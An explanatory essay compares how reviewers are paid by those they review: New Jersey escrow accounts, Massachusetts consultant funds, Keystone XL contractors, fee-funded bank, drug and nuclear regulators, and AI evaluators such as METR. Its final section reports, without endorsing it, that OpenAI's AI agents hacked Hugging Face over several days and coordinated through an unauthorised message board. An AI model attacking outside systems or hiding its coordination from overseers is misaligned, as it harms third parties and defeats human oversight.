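Property developers in New Jersey have to pay for their own inspections in advance through escrow accounts, unlike the factories in the Gujarat experiment, which paid nothing into the central pool. When a developer applies to a town for permission to build, the town hires engineers, planners and lawyers to check the plans and, later, the construction work. The developer deposits money for their fees, and the town pays them from the deposit.

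New Jersey's 1975 Municipal Land Use Law regulates these accounts in unusual detail. The legislature added rules on interest in 1985, on charges and invoices in 1991, and on disputes in 1995. The town that holds the money is also the expert's client and decides whether the developer may build, so it isn't a neutral holder.

### The deposit

A town that wants a deposit for reviewing plans must set the initial amount by ordinance. Section 53.2 of the law, in the New Jersey Statutes, requires the amount to be reasonable for the scale and complexity of the project. If the project divides land into building lots, the town bases the deposit on the number of lots. For other sites, it uses the area of the land, the floor space of the buildings or an extra factor for high-traffic uses such as drive-throughs. One local ordinance on eCode360, an online library of municipal codes, sets the first deposit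 at five times the standard application fee. Fixed formulas make it harder for a town to charge an unpopular applicant more than a favoured one.

Under section 53.1 of New Jersey's law, *Interest on deposits with municipalities*, a deposit above $5,000 remains the applicant's property until the town spends it. This settles in advance the equivalent of the SEC's question about who would own the fees if a rating board became insolvent. The town must hold the money in trust in an interest-bearing account and tell the applicant where it is. If the year's interest is $100 or less, the town need not pay it to the applicant. Above $100, all the interest belongs to the applicant, except that the town may keep up to a third for administrative costs, as the Township of Shamong does.

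The $5,000 threshold dates from 1985. *NJ A916* (2018), a bill in the New Jersey Legislature to double it, did not pass. The Legislature also considered requiring a separate account for each applicant, but the section it enacted does not include that wording. A town can therefore apparently keep several deposits in one bank account if it records them separately. A shared account is cheaper to run but makes it easier to cover one developer's shortfall with another's money.

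Towns still use the system. The Borough of Highlands' *Escrow Performance Guarantee Workflow* (2026) provides for one account to pay the attorney, planner and engineer who review an application, and another to pay for the engineer's inspections during construction.

### What the expert may charge

The town's chief financial officer makes every payment, so the developer never pays the expert directly. The developer's money covers professional time and actual out-of-pocket expenses. The town may not charge the account for its clerks, overheads or meeting rooms.

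An outside expert must charge the same rate as for similar work that the town pays for with its own money, because a town has little reason to haggle over a bill that someone else will pay. South Korea left this problem to negotiation. For experts on the town's staff, the charge cannot exceed twice their basic hourly pay. An engineer who earns $60 an hour can cost the developer up to $120 an hour, or $1,200 for a ten-hour review.

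Neither rule limits the number of hours. The law requires the work to be "reasonable and necessary", which leaves much open to dispute. It also bars experts from charging for work on matters that only a state agency can approve, unless they need to consult that agency.

If the town replaces an expert midway through a project, it must pay for the time the new expert spends learning about the project. This puts DeAngelo's learning cost on the party that can dismiss the expert, so the town has at least a small financial reason to keep an expert whose findings it dislikes.

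Every month, the expert must submit a voucher that names the people who did the work and gives their hourly rates, expenses and hours for each date, to the nearest quarter-hour. The developer gets a copy at the same time. The chief financial officer also sends the developer a statement of deposits, interest, payments and the remaining balance, monthly if charges exceed $1,000 a month and quarterly otherwise. Some towns seem to have been slow to comply. The New Jersey Division of Local Government Services' *Developer Escrow Reporting Practices* (1998) reported that developers still complained that nobody told them what had happened to their deposits.

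Charges for inspections during construction are also capped. The town can require a deposit of up to 5% of the cost of the streets, sewers and other improvements that the developer has guaranteed to complete, or $500 if that is more, and can exceed this limit only in extraordinary circumstances. It can also require up to 5% of the cost of private site work that the guarantee does not cover. The town's engineer estimates these costs, so a high estimate raises the ceiling on the engineer's own fees. To limit the incentive to overestimate, the law ties the estimate to documented local construction costs and lets the developer appeal it.

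### When the balance runs low

A developer can pay inspection fees in two equal instalments if they total less than $10,000, or in four if they total $10,000 or more. The next instalment falls due when the balance drops to 10% of the total. If the full amount proves too small, the town can ask for more, but its engineer must first sign a written request that lists the remaining inspections and estimates their time and cost.

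The law sets no such trigger for the review of plans. The chief financial officer notifies the applicant that the account is short, and for work to continue, the applicant must "within a reasonable time period" add an amount that both sides agree on. This loose rule is probably enough here, because an applicant who refuses to pay delays its own permission, and every month of delay costs it money.

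A developer halfway through construction, by contrast, already has permission and may want fewer inspections. Until January 2018, the law forbade the town's engineer to carry out any inspection that the account could not cover, so a developer could hold off inspectors by letting the account run out. An amendment passed in the 2017 session removed that prohibition. Required health and safety inspections must now go ahead even when the account is short, and the town recovers their cost from the next deposit.

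Local ordinances can further protect against non-payment by developers. One township's code on eCode360 forbids the town from delaying an expert's pay while it waits for the developer's money, so the town bears the risk that the developer won't pay. Another eCode360 ordinance bars anyone from occupying a building until the developer has paid what it owes the escrow account.

### A ledger from first deposit to refund

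In an invented example, a developer guarantees improvements that will cost $800,000, and the town requires the full 5%, or $40,000, for inspections. The developer chooses to pay in four instalments of $10,000, paying the next one whenever the balance drops to $4,000. The engineer charges $150 an hour.

| Event | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| First instalment, 25% of $40,000 | +$10,000 | $10,000 |
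| First invoice, 40 hours | −$6,000 | $4,000 |
| Second instalment, due at 10% of $40,000 | +$10,000 | $14,000 |
| Second invoice, 50 hours | −$7,500 | $6,500 |
| Six disputed hours credited after an appeal | +$900 | $7,400 |
| Final bill, 18 hours | −$2,700 | $4,700 |
| Interest for the year | +$150 | $4,850 |
| Town keeps a third of the interest | −$50 | $4,800 |
| Refund to the developer | −$4,800 | $0 |

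The developer disputes six hours on the second invoice because the engineer spent them answering questions about the first one. The town can pay the whole invoice while the appeal is pending, so the engineer does not have to wait. When the appeal succeeds, the engineer repays the disputed $900 to the town, which credits the account.

Once the town approves the finished work, the developer sends a notice by certified mail to close the account. The engineer then has 30 days to submit a final bill, and the chief financial officer has another 45 days to send a final accounting and the refund.

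The balance never falls to $4,000 again after the second instalment, so the last two instalments never come due. The developer pays $15,300 in fees, well below the $40,000 maximum. A New Jersey town must return the surplus, though some public agencies carry it forward. The developer does not control the engineer's hours, so the main way to get a larger refund is to build properly and avoid repeat visits.

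The 10% trigger depends on bills the town has paid, but the engineer bills only once a month, so fees can exceed the deposit before a top-up is due. If the engineer had worked 80 hours in the first month, the $12,000 invoice would have used up the first deposit and left $2,000 uncovered. A deposit larger than the biggest likely monthly bill would avoid this problem, as would a trigger that counted work done but not yet billed.

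### Overbilling and the Wynfield case

Under this system the developer cannot refuse to pay an expert, choose a friendlier one or make the fee depend on the result. But the town chooses the expert and the developer pays, so neither the town nor the expert has much reason to keep the bill down.

The developer can therefore appeal charges under section 53.2a, *Applicant notification to dispute charges*. It must first complain in writing to the town's governing body. If that fails, it can go to the county construction board of appeals within 45 days of receiving the expert's voucher, or within 60 days of the town's statement if the expert never sent a copy of the voucher. The developer can challenge up to six months of charges together to show a pattern. The board must decide within 10 business days unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. If the board misses the deadline, the developer can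 treat the appeal as refused and go to court. While the appeal is pending, the town may not hold up inspections, permits or approvals because of it.

In a case decided by the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division (2006), Hamburg Borough had hired an engineering firm, Killam Associates, to oversee an eleven-house subdivision built by the Wynfield Corporation. Killam's invoices gave a total for unnamed "Professional Personnel" and left out the dates, hours and rates that the law required. Wynfield obtained more detailed records from the borough and found charges for secretaries, an unnecessary map, project coordination and time spent answering its questions about the bills.

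Wynfield appealed to the county board in March 2001. At the hearing that August, the borough's lawyer declined to take part and left the argument to Killam's lawyer, as one might expect, since the borough was not paying the bill. The board disallowed some charges and halved the secretaries' hourly rate from $50 to $25. A trial court then disallowed a total of $3,362.62, and later another $1,000 for travel time that Killam could not document. The appeals court upheld both amounts in April 2006.

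Wynfield had spent more than five years recovering less than $4,400, and the courts refused to make Killam pay Wynfield's legal fees. The lawsuit also revealed that between 1995 and 2001, Killam had billed separately for secretaries on at least 360 projects and sent inadequate invoices on at least 600. Wynfield wanted to sue on behalf of the other developers too, but the court held that the statutory appeal was the only remedy, and most of them had probably missed the deadline for it by then.

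The ruling followed a 1994 decision, *Neelthak*, in which the same court refused to let developers sue a town's engineers directly. The court reasoned that the engineers' main duty was to the planning board. This helps independence, because an engineer whom any disappointed developer could sue for damages would have a strong reason to be lenient, but it also makes it harder to recover money from an engineer who overcharges.

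A developer can also turn its right to question bills against a strict inspector. Killam could not recover the $660.93 it had charged for dealing with Wynfield's complaints. Those complaints were justified, but a developer who questioned every invoice from an engineer it disliked could impose the same kind of unpaid work. The county board limits this harm because it, rather than the developer, decides which charges to disallow.

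An ordinance in the borough of Fair Lawn required applicants for zoning exceptions to pay for a public advocate and the experts he hired. A court struck it down in 2005 because section 53.2 was meant to limit the cost of applying, according to case notes in the New Jersey Statutes. Applicants must pay for experts who advise the town, but they do not have to pay for someone to argue against them.

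### Massachusetts: narrow grounds for rejecting the expert

Massachusetts also lets towns and cities charge applicants for outside consultants, but its law, *Section 53G*, deals more with the choice of consultant. Local rules must let the applicant appeal that choice to the city council or the town's board of selectmen. The applicant can appeal only on the grounds that the consultant has a conflict of interest or lacks the minimum qualifications (a degree in a relevant field or three years' practice), not because the consultant is strict, slow or expensive.

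If the council or selectmen do not decide within a month, the choice stands. The deadline for deciding the application is extended by the length of the appeal, so an applicant cannot use up the time for a decision by appealing. The applicant may still be able to go to court, but only on the same two grounds.

The municipal treasurer keeps the money in a special account, apart from other funds, and the board reviewing the application decides how to spend it. The Hamilton Board of Health's *Rules for Hiring Outside Consultants* (2017) provide for such an account. The Massachusetts Division of Local Services' *Special Revolving Funds for Outside Consultant Fees* (2017) explains that a board can spend the money without a further vote on the town's budget. This protects the review from local politicians who might cut off its funding.

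When the project is complete, the applicant gets back any surplus with interest, along with a final report on the account. The municipal accountant also reports on the account every year. The town publishes that report, and a copy goes to the state's bureau of accounts. New Jersey's escrow sections require no similar public report. Such a report might have exposed Killam's billing sooner than the private invoices did.

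Section 53G regulates price in much less detail. Fees must be reasonable, but the section contains no formula for hourly rates, no top-up trigger and no procedure for disputing a bill. Under New Jersey's escrow rules, by contrast, a developer can challenge every quarter-hour billed but not the expert's appointment. The two approaches would work well together. An applicant has a legitimate interest in not being overcharged and in not having a competitor review its plans, and protecting those interests does not require a general right to reject the inspector.

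### Experts who depend on the town

Both states shift the choice of reviewer to a public body that may have its own views about a project. Killam applied to Hamburg for its engineering work in 2000 and again in 2001, so the borough could have dropped it at the end of either year. If a town's leaders want a new shopping centre, an engineer who finds serious faults in the plans may worry about losing the next contract. If the town opposes the project, the engineer has a reason to look for faults and can bill the developer for the time.

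The fee rules do at least prevent the town from profiting from the review account, apart from a share of the interest. By contrast, New Jersey Courts' *Blackridge Realty, Inc. vs. City of Long Branch, et al* upheld a negotiated $2 million payment from a developer to a city under the state's separate redevelopment law, which does not limit such payments to the direct costs of the project. A city that expects such a payment has a reason to want the project to succeed.

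The expert's independence is also of limited use if the town ignores the advice. In 2011 a court rejected a claim that Old Bridge's planning board had handed its authority to its consultants when it approved a large retail complex. The consultants had helped evaluate the plans, but the board made the decision.

None of this evidence shows whether an engineer paid from escrow finds more faults than one the developer hires, because the court cases and the state's 1998 notice are about money. The escrow sections do not require anything like Gujarat's back-checks. The case for these accounts rests on the incentives they remove and on decades of practical use.

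### Federal reviews: the agency chooses, the applicant pays

The National Environmental Policy Act requires U.S. federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, including whether to grant permits. For a major project, the agency produces a long study called an environmental impact statement, often with a contractor's help. Commonly, the agency selects and supervises the contractor, but the applicant signs the contract and pays for the work.

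Officials at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which reviews many gas pipelines, told government inspectors that applicants were willing to pay for a contractor because the commission's own staff would have taken longer. They said the contractor also did much of the "grunt work" at no cost to taxpayers.

The best-known test of this arrangement was Keystone XL, a proposed oil pipeline from Alberta to the Gulf Coast. The State Department had to review it because it would cross the border. After members of Congress asked whether the pipeline company, TransCanada, had improperly influenced the choice of contractor, the department's Office of Inspector General investigated. Its *Special Review of the Keystone XL Pipeline Permit Process* (2012) found no evidence that TransCanada had done so.

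But TransCanada had played a large part in the selection. It drafted the request for proposals, which the department revised, and sent it to nine companies it had chosen. Four replied. TransCanada interviewed them, ranked three and sent those three proposals to the department. The department chose TransCanada's first preference, Cardno Entrix.

The inspectors called TransCanada's influence "minimal" because officials had evaluated the three proposals themselves. Some evidence supports this. When TransCanada applied to build an earlier pipeline, it ranked Tetra Tech first, but the department picked Cardno Entrix. Officials also said that two of the three Keystone XL bids did not meet the terms of the request. However, the department could choose only from firms that TransCanada had invited and then shortlisted. TransCanada might never have invited a contractor known for strictness, and the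 department could not have fixed that by choosing independently among the remaining firms.

Cardno Entrix had worked on four federal pipeline reviews, including the one for Keystone XL, in which TransCanada or an affiliate was the applicant. It had also done a small amount of work on two projects that TransCanada later bought. The inspectors did not consider these relationships a conflict of interest, but they found that the department had never independently checked the firm's statements about conflicts.

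Friends of the Earth (2012), an environmental group that criticised the review, pointed to an informal test described in it. Officials at the energy commission treated a financial relationship as minimal if it brought in less than 1% of a contractor's annual revenue. That is far stricter than the 15% threshold for company auditors, but it has the same flaw of measuring dependence across the whole firm. The fees Enron paid its auditor would have passed both tests. Friends of the Earth also complained that the inspectors had ignored the influence of a TransCanada lobbyist who had been a senior official in the presidential campaign of Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state. If the lobbying had worked, giving the State Department more control over the choice of contractor would not have helped.

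### A second contractor and a second review

The inspectors advised the department to keep as much control of the selection as possible and reduce the applicant's role. The department adopted a new process in May 2012, the month TransCanada submitted a new application. A panel of six officials interviewed three candidates, and an assistant secretary approved the choice of Environmental Resources Management (ERM). ERM needed the department's permission to communicate with TransCanada about anything except billing.

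Campaign groups then complained that members of ERM's team had worked for TransCanada. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Keystone XL Pipeline Project Compliance Follow-up Review* (2014) found that they had done that work before joining ERM and that none of it concerned Keystone XL. It concluded that the department had substantially followed its selection rules and had checked effectively for conflicts.

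That second conclusion is weakly supported because the inspectors had to rely mainly on interviews with the officials whose work they were reviewing. The department had not written down its analysis of specific conflicts before May 2013. It had also published a redacted version of ERM's proposal and withheld ERM's later disclosures, which made critics suspect a cover-up. The inspectors made four recommendations on clearer rules, better records and fuller publication. The State Department Office of Inspector General lists the first, on explaining the selection and conflict checks more fully, as implemented.

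Raúl Grijalva, a Democratic congressman who opposed the pipeline, objected that the inspectors had asked only whether the department "followed its own flawed process", the Associated Press reported. His objection was fair, because nobody repeated ERM's environmental analysis and the review therefore could not show whether it was sound.

The legal definition of a conflict was also narrow. In 1981 the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversaw these reviews, said that a contractor's interest in a project included any known benefit other than a better professional reputation. Two years later it narrowed this position, saying it doubted there would be an inherent conflict if the contract contained no incentive clauses and no guarantee of future work on the project. In 1998 a federal appeals court similarly held that merely expecting construction work on a project was not enough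 to invalidate a contractor's study. But DeAngelo's argument applies even when a contractor only hopes for future work and has no guarantee of it.

Courts have sometimes accepted an impact statement even when an agency broke conflict-of-interest rules. In a 1991 case, the Federal Aviation Administration had failed to obtain a declaration from a contractor that had separate project-related work with the applicant. The court ordered the agency to get the declaration but did not invalidate the impact statement. The judges mainly considered whether the agency had supervised the work closely enough to keep it objective.

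Even under the 2012 rules, TransCanada received and paid ERM's bills. An applicant waiting for a permit has good reason to pay its contractor so that the work continues, but that reason weakens once the study is finished. An account like New Jersey's would have solved this problem at little cost, because the department already controlled the selection and supervised the work.

Federal law has since given applicants more control. In 2023 Congress told agencies to create procedures that let an applicant prepare its own impact statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must still evaluate the statement independently and take responsibility for it. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, leaving agencies to rely on their own procedures. An applicant that prepares its own statement can choose the consultants as well as pay them, so the review depends heavily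 on whether the agency has enough skilled staff to spot what the consultants left out.

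## Regulators funded by those they supervise

With an escrow account, a developer pays for inspections of its own project and gets back what the inspectors did not spend. With a levy, every organisation in an industry pays the regulator under a published formula, and the regulator spends the total wherever it sees the greatest need. No organisation's payment is tied to a particular inspection, and an official who makes an unwelcome finding still earns the same salary.

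*Funding*, an online guide for regulators from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, says a regulator's income should be enough for the job and come from a source that does not distort its decisions. Four American levies are designed to meet these two criteria in different ways.

### Who sets the levy and what happens to a surplus

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which operate under a federal charter. It sets its own rates, and each bank pays twice a year according to its size, with 2026 payments due on 31 March and 30 September (Orrick, 2025). The OCC also charges $137 an hour for special examinations and investigations, but it does not bill separately for ordinary supervision.

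The OCC charges a surcharge to banks that need closer supervision. Its *Notice of Fees Semiannual Assessment* justifies the surcharge by the extra cost of supervising them. Since the OCC judges each bank's condition, an adverse finding can raise the agency's income. The surcharge is a little like the contingent fees that auditors may not accept, except that it rewards strictness and the money goes to the agency rather than the examiner.

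If the OCC collects too much, it can lower the rates it charges all banks. In September 2025 it cut them by 30% for assets below $40 billion and 22% for assets above that (OCC *Bulletin 2025-21*). It kept the lower rates for 2026.

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, gets most of its money from audit firms' clients. The board adopts a budget and a "support fee", and the SEC approves both. For 2026 the SEC approved a $362 million budget and a $306 million fee, CFO Dive reported. Listed companies owe $280.3 million of the fee and securities brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. Audit firms do not pay the fee, so they cannot withhold it to punish a harsh inspection.

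The 2026 fee includes a small credit for earlier payments. Automatic federal spending cuts had stopped the PCAOB from spending $22.8 million in 2025, which it carried forward. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* explains that the equivalent cut for 2026 was only $20.6 million, so the PCAOB reduced the new fee by the $2.2 million difference. A company that paid in 2025 but had left the stock market by 2026 would not have benefited. A levy usually returns a surplus to whoever pays next, which is cheaper than refunding thousands of past payers but less exact.

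The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover about 100% of its budget, excluding the cost of certain activities, from fees. It charges companies service fees for specific work that benefits them, such as the review of a licence application (NRC, *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). Annual fees make up the rest.

The NRC had to recover $818.8 million for fiscal 2026 and expected $188.2 million of it to come from service fees and $630.6 million from annual fees, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. The annual fee for an operating power reactor was about $5.55 million. If the NRC expects less income from applications, it has to plan for higher annual fees or a smaller budget.

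The commission also adjusts its fees for unpaid bills. It adds the invoices it expects to remain unpaid during the year and subtracts the late payments it expects on older ones. The NRC put the net addition for fiscal 2026 at $0.3 million. Other licensees temporarily cover a late payer's bill and benefit from lower fees when it pays, so the commission, unlike an unpaid auditor, does not become a creditor with a stake in the payer's survival.

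Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application fee when they submit a drug for review and a yearly fee for certain approved products. Congress sets the rules in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), and the FDA calculates the rates. The fee for an application with clinical data fell from $4.68 million in fiscal 2026 to $4.60 million in fiscal 2027, even though the programme's base revenue rose by almost 6% to $1.52 billion, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

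A regulator's fee can fall while its revenue rises because the fee depends on how many companies share the cost. The FDA bases its application fee on a ten-year average of paying applications, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026). Suppose a regulator needs $460 million from application fees and expects 100 applications. It charges $4.6 million each, but if only 90 arrive, it is $46 million short.

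A reserve can cover such a gap. Since fiscal 2025, the FDA has been able to raise or lower its total animal drug fee revenue to keep its operating reserve at a suitable level, according to Lachman Consultants' *FY2027 Animal Drug User Fees Announced* (2026). The regulator can then finish reviews in a year when fee revenue is low without asking an applicant for more money mid-review.

### Examiners who work inside the bank

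At the largest American banks, some government examiners work on the premises all year. These resident examiners work for the OCC or another supervisor, which chooses them and pays their salaries. The bank's assessments help fund the OCC, but they go into its general budget, so examiners' pay does not depend on the bank where they work.

Federal law bars examiners from taking gifts from the banks they examine and restricts their borrowing from those banks. Senior examiners must also wait a year after leaving the government before taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw. The OCC normally reassigns the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years, the same limit that applies to the partner who leads a company audit. Rotation probably does more good in bank supervision than in auditing, because the examiner's agency, unlike an audit firm, is not selling the bank anything.

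Being close to a bank helps examiners find things that its accounts do not show. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, distinguish easily verified facts, such as whether a bank has enough capital, from matters that require judgement, such as how well it manages risk. They review several studies of cases in which a supervisor closed a regional office and made staff further away responsible for its banks. The banks generally took more risk and became less profitable. These studies did not test resident examiners directly, but they suggest that distance makes supervision worse.

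Examiners who spend years inside a bank risk coming to share its point of view. Economists call it "capture" when a regulator adopts the aims of the industry it oversees. Hirtle and Kovner find mixed evidence on whether examiners' career prospects affect their judgement. More recent work suggests that capture may not play a large role in the United States or Europe.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

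An American bank can have a state charter instead of a federal one. The state's banking department then supervises it together with a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The state charges the bank for supervision, but the federal agency does not charge it for examinations.

A 1994 law led many state and federal examiners to take turns examining each bank, switching every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. A bank in trouble could not choose the more lenient examiner, because the rotation followed a set schedule.

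Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and only banks rated 1 or 2 took part in the rotation. Federal examiners made 62% of downgrades but only 45% of upgrades. For downgrades to 3 or worse, which signal moderate to extreme concern, the federal share was 69%. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits after a federal examination.

The ratings alone do not show whether state examiners were too lenient or federal ones too strict. But banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to get into serious trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the two ratings raised the likelihood by 40%. Federal examinations had no detectable effect on the growth of banks' lending.

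The 1994 law provides a second test. Before the rotation began, both regulators took part in every examination of these banks. Afterward, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme, as one would expect if the stricter regulator now examined them only half the time.

Fees might explain why the state regulators were more lenient. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examines the link between a bank regulator's funding and its incentives. Agarwal and colleagues could test this link only indirectly because they did not know what each bank paid. They used bank size as a proxy for fees, since state fees rise with assets. The gap between state and federal ratings was about 30% wider for a bank one standard deviation larger.

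This fits the idea that regulators go easy on the banks that pay them most. But large banks also employ more local people, are harder to examine and can more easily afford to switch regulators. Local unemployment mattered more than size, with a one-standard-deviation increase in unemployment widening the gap by around 50%. States that spent more of their budget on training examiners were closer to the federal standard, so some of the leniency may have come from a lack of skill.

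The study found no support for corruption as an explanation. Fewer examiners had moved to jobs in finance from lenient states than from stricter ones, the opposite of what one might expect if examiners were lenient because they hoped for those jobs. The study is strong evidence that different regulators can apply the same rules differently, but much weaker evidence that fees are the reason.

The state supervisors' professional association objected to an earlier draft in a letter to the economists (CSBS, 2012). It argued that state and federal examiners work closely together and often agree on a rating jointly, and that a harsher rating is not necessarily the correct one. Cooperation does not convincingly explain the gap, because it should bring the two sides' ratings closer. The results also held when the economists left out larger FDIC-supervised banks, which normally had joint examinations.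 The objection that the harsher rating may not be correct is stronger, but the banks with the widest gaps later ran into trouble, which partly answers it.

The association was right to challenge the draft's claim about capture. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had attributed the differences between states partly to capture, but in their 2013 version they found no support for the corruption hypothesis.

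### Supervisors that banks can leave

A state-chartered bank could not choose which regulator examined it next, but it could change its charter. JPMorgan Chase switched its main bank from a national to a state charter and back during the years that Agarwal and colleagues studied. A bank that gives up its national charter no longer pays the OCC's assessments.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) was the only one of the four federal banking agencies that depended almost entirely on fees from the companies it oversaw, according to American Banker's *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, argues that this dependence gives the OCC a reason to court banks, and that the agency has undercut stricter state rules to attract them.

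In an invented example, a bank pays its regulator $20 million a year, and a strict rating raises the chance that the bank will change regulators by 10 percentage points. The strict rating therefore has an expected cost to the regulator of $2 million a year. If the bank cannot switch, the expected cost is zero, even though the bank pays the same levy. The ability to switch gives the bank back some of the power to choose its regulator that the levy was supposed to remove.

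In 2007, Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, used this power to move to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal regulator of savings banks, which was also funded by the firms it supervised. The official inquiry into the financial crisis, as cited by Agarwal and colleagues, linked the move to the OCC's closer scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's dislike of some of Countrywide's mortgages.

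The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets that failed in September 2008. A congressional investigation largely blamed the failure on late corrective action and inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. A Senate inquiry found that Washington Mutual had supplied 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue. That share is close to the 15% threshold at which an audit firm's dependence on one client triggers extra safeguards. No comparable threshold required outside review of the OTS's work.

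Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis and gave most of its banks to the OCC. *The death of a regulator* found that supervision became stricter and that the former OTS banks then increased their small business lending by roughly 10%, perhaps because they got better at assessing and managing loans. The OCC was also funded by fees, so the change does not isolate the effect of fee funding, but it does show that two regulators with similar funding can differ greatly in strictness.

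### Budgets that depend on pleasing someone

A levy protects a regulator's judgement best when the payers cannot switch to another supervisor and the regulator's budget does not depend on pleasing them. Drug review in the United States meets the first condition, because companies need the FDA's approval to sell a new drug there, but it meets the second less fully.

The FDA's authority to collect prescription drug fees lasts five years at a time. It next expires in September 2027, when the agency will need a new law to keep collecting them, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over the programme's goals, which include deadlines for reviewing applications. The standard goal for most new drugs is ten months from the date the FDA accepts the application for review. Companies can collectively press for faster reviews in return for supporting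 the next law, though they cannot withhold the fee from a strict reviewer.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that approvals clustered shortly before these deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline had higher rates of later safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe safety warnings. FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of the research, published in 2008.

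The researchers did not assign deadlines at random, and the most difficult applications may take up all the available time, so some of the drugs approved late may have been riskier anyway. Any harm from the deadlines probably came from haste rather than a wish to please a particular company. A flat fee that no applicant can withhold would not fix that, but a longer deadline or more reviewers might.

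The PCAOB depends more on the SEC than on the companies that pay its support fee. When the SEC approved the PCAOB's 2026 budget, it cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%. SEC chair Paul Atkins called control of the budget "a crucial check" on the board's power over audit firms and likened the support fee to a tax on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

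A regulator that can set its own levy without outside approval has little reason to control its costs. But whoever approves the budget can weaken inspections by cutting it, without overruling any inspector. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget, so companies that want a less active PCAOB have to persuade the SEC instead of withholding their own payments. This is harder, but it leaves them with some influence.

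Politicians can limit what a regulator charges as well as what it spends. The NRC's 2026 fee rule set fixed caps on service fees, as a presidential order required. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, had supported fee reform but opposed caps for licensing decisions that need a final safety evaluation, and doubted that such caps would make reviews more efficient. If a difficult design needs more work than the capped fee covers, the NRC must find the money elsewhere, perhaps from other licensees' annual fees, or do less checking.

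## How evaluators of frontier AI are funded in 2026

Unlike American bank supervisors, evaluators of frontier AI usually can't require the companies they examine to pay them or give them access. Anyone who wants to test an unreleased model needs its developer's permission. Some evaluators take money from developers, and others rely on donations. Both may also accept in-kind support, such as free use of a model or a desk in the developer's office.

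### METR's donors and free credits

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK government's AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from the European AI Office, which pays it for technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks.

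METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Donors may pay them over several years, so the total is not an annual budget. Still, an organisation with this much support can easily turn down a developer's fee.

METR was once less strict about who could donate. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. That limit was far looser than the 15% threshold for company auditors, although it applied to many people rather than one client. Under the current rule in *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule's wording does not cover former employees, some of whom may still own shares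 in the company they left.

Developers do give METR free use of their models, for which they normally charge customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, mentioned free computing credits and access to unreleased models. Barnes added that several developers let METR use their models for research even when it was not evaluating anything, and she listed this as one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

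A theft in March 2026 gives some idea of how much this support is worth. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that let software use a developer's public models on METR's account. Over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The developer had supplied the credits free, and METR had no way to cap spending on them. METR's researchers normally used the models so heavily that the theft was hard to distinguish from their own work.

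### The $400,000 inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate: two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who was working for METR on contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

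*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That is about $22,000 per researcher per day on site. The three researchers needed this much computing because they had far too much material to read themselves and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

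The credits were worth less than 0.6% of what METR had just raised, so METR could have afforded them. But paying would not have made the inquiry much more independent, because OpenAI also controlled the records, the building and the length of the visit. The model that read the records also came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so the investigation may have missed whatever models in that family tend to miss. METR could have asked to use a competitor's model, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

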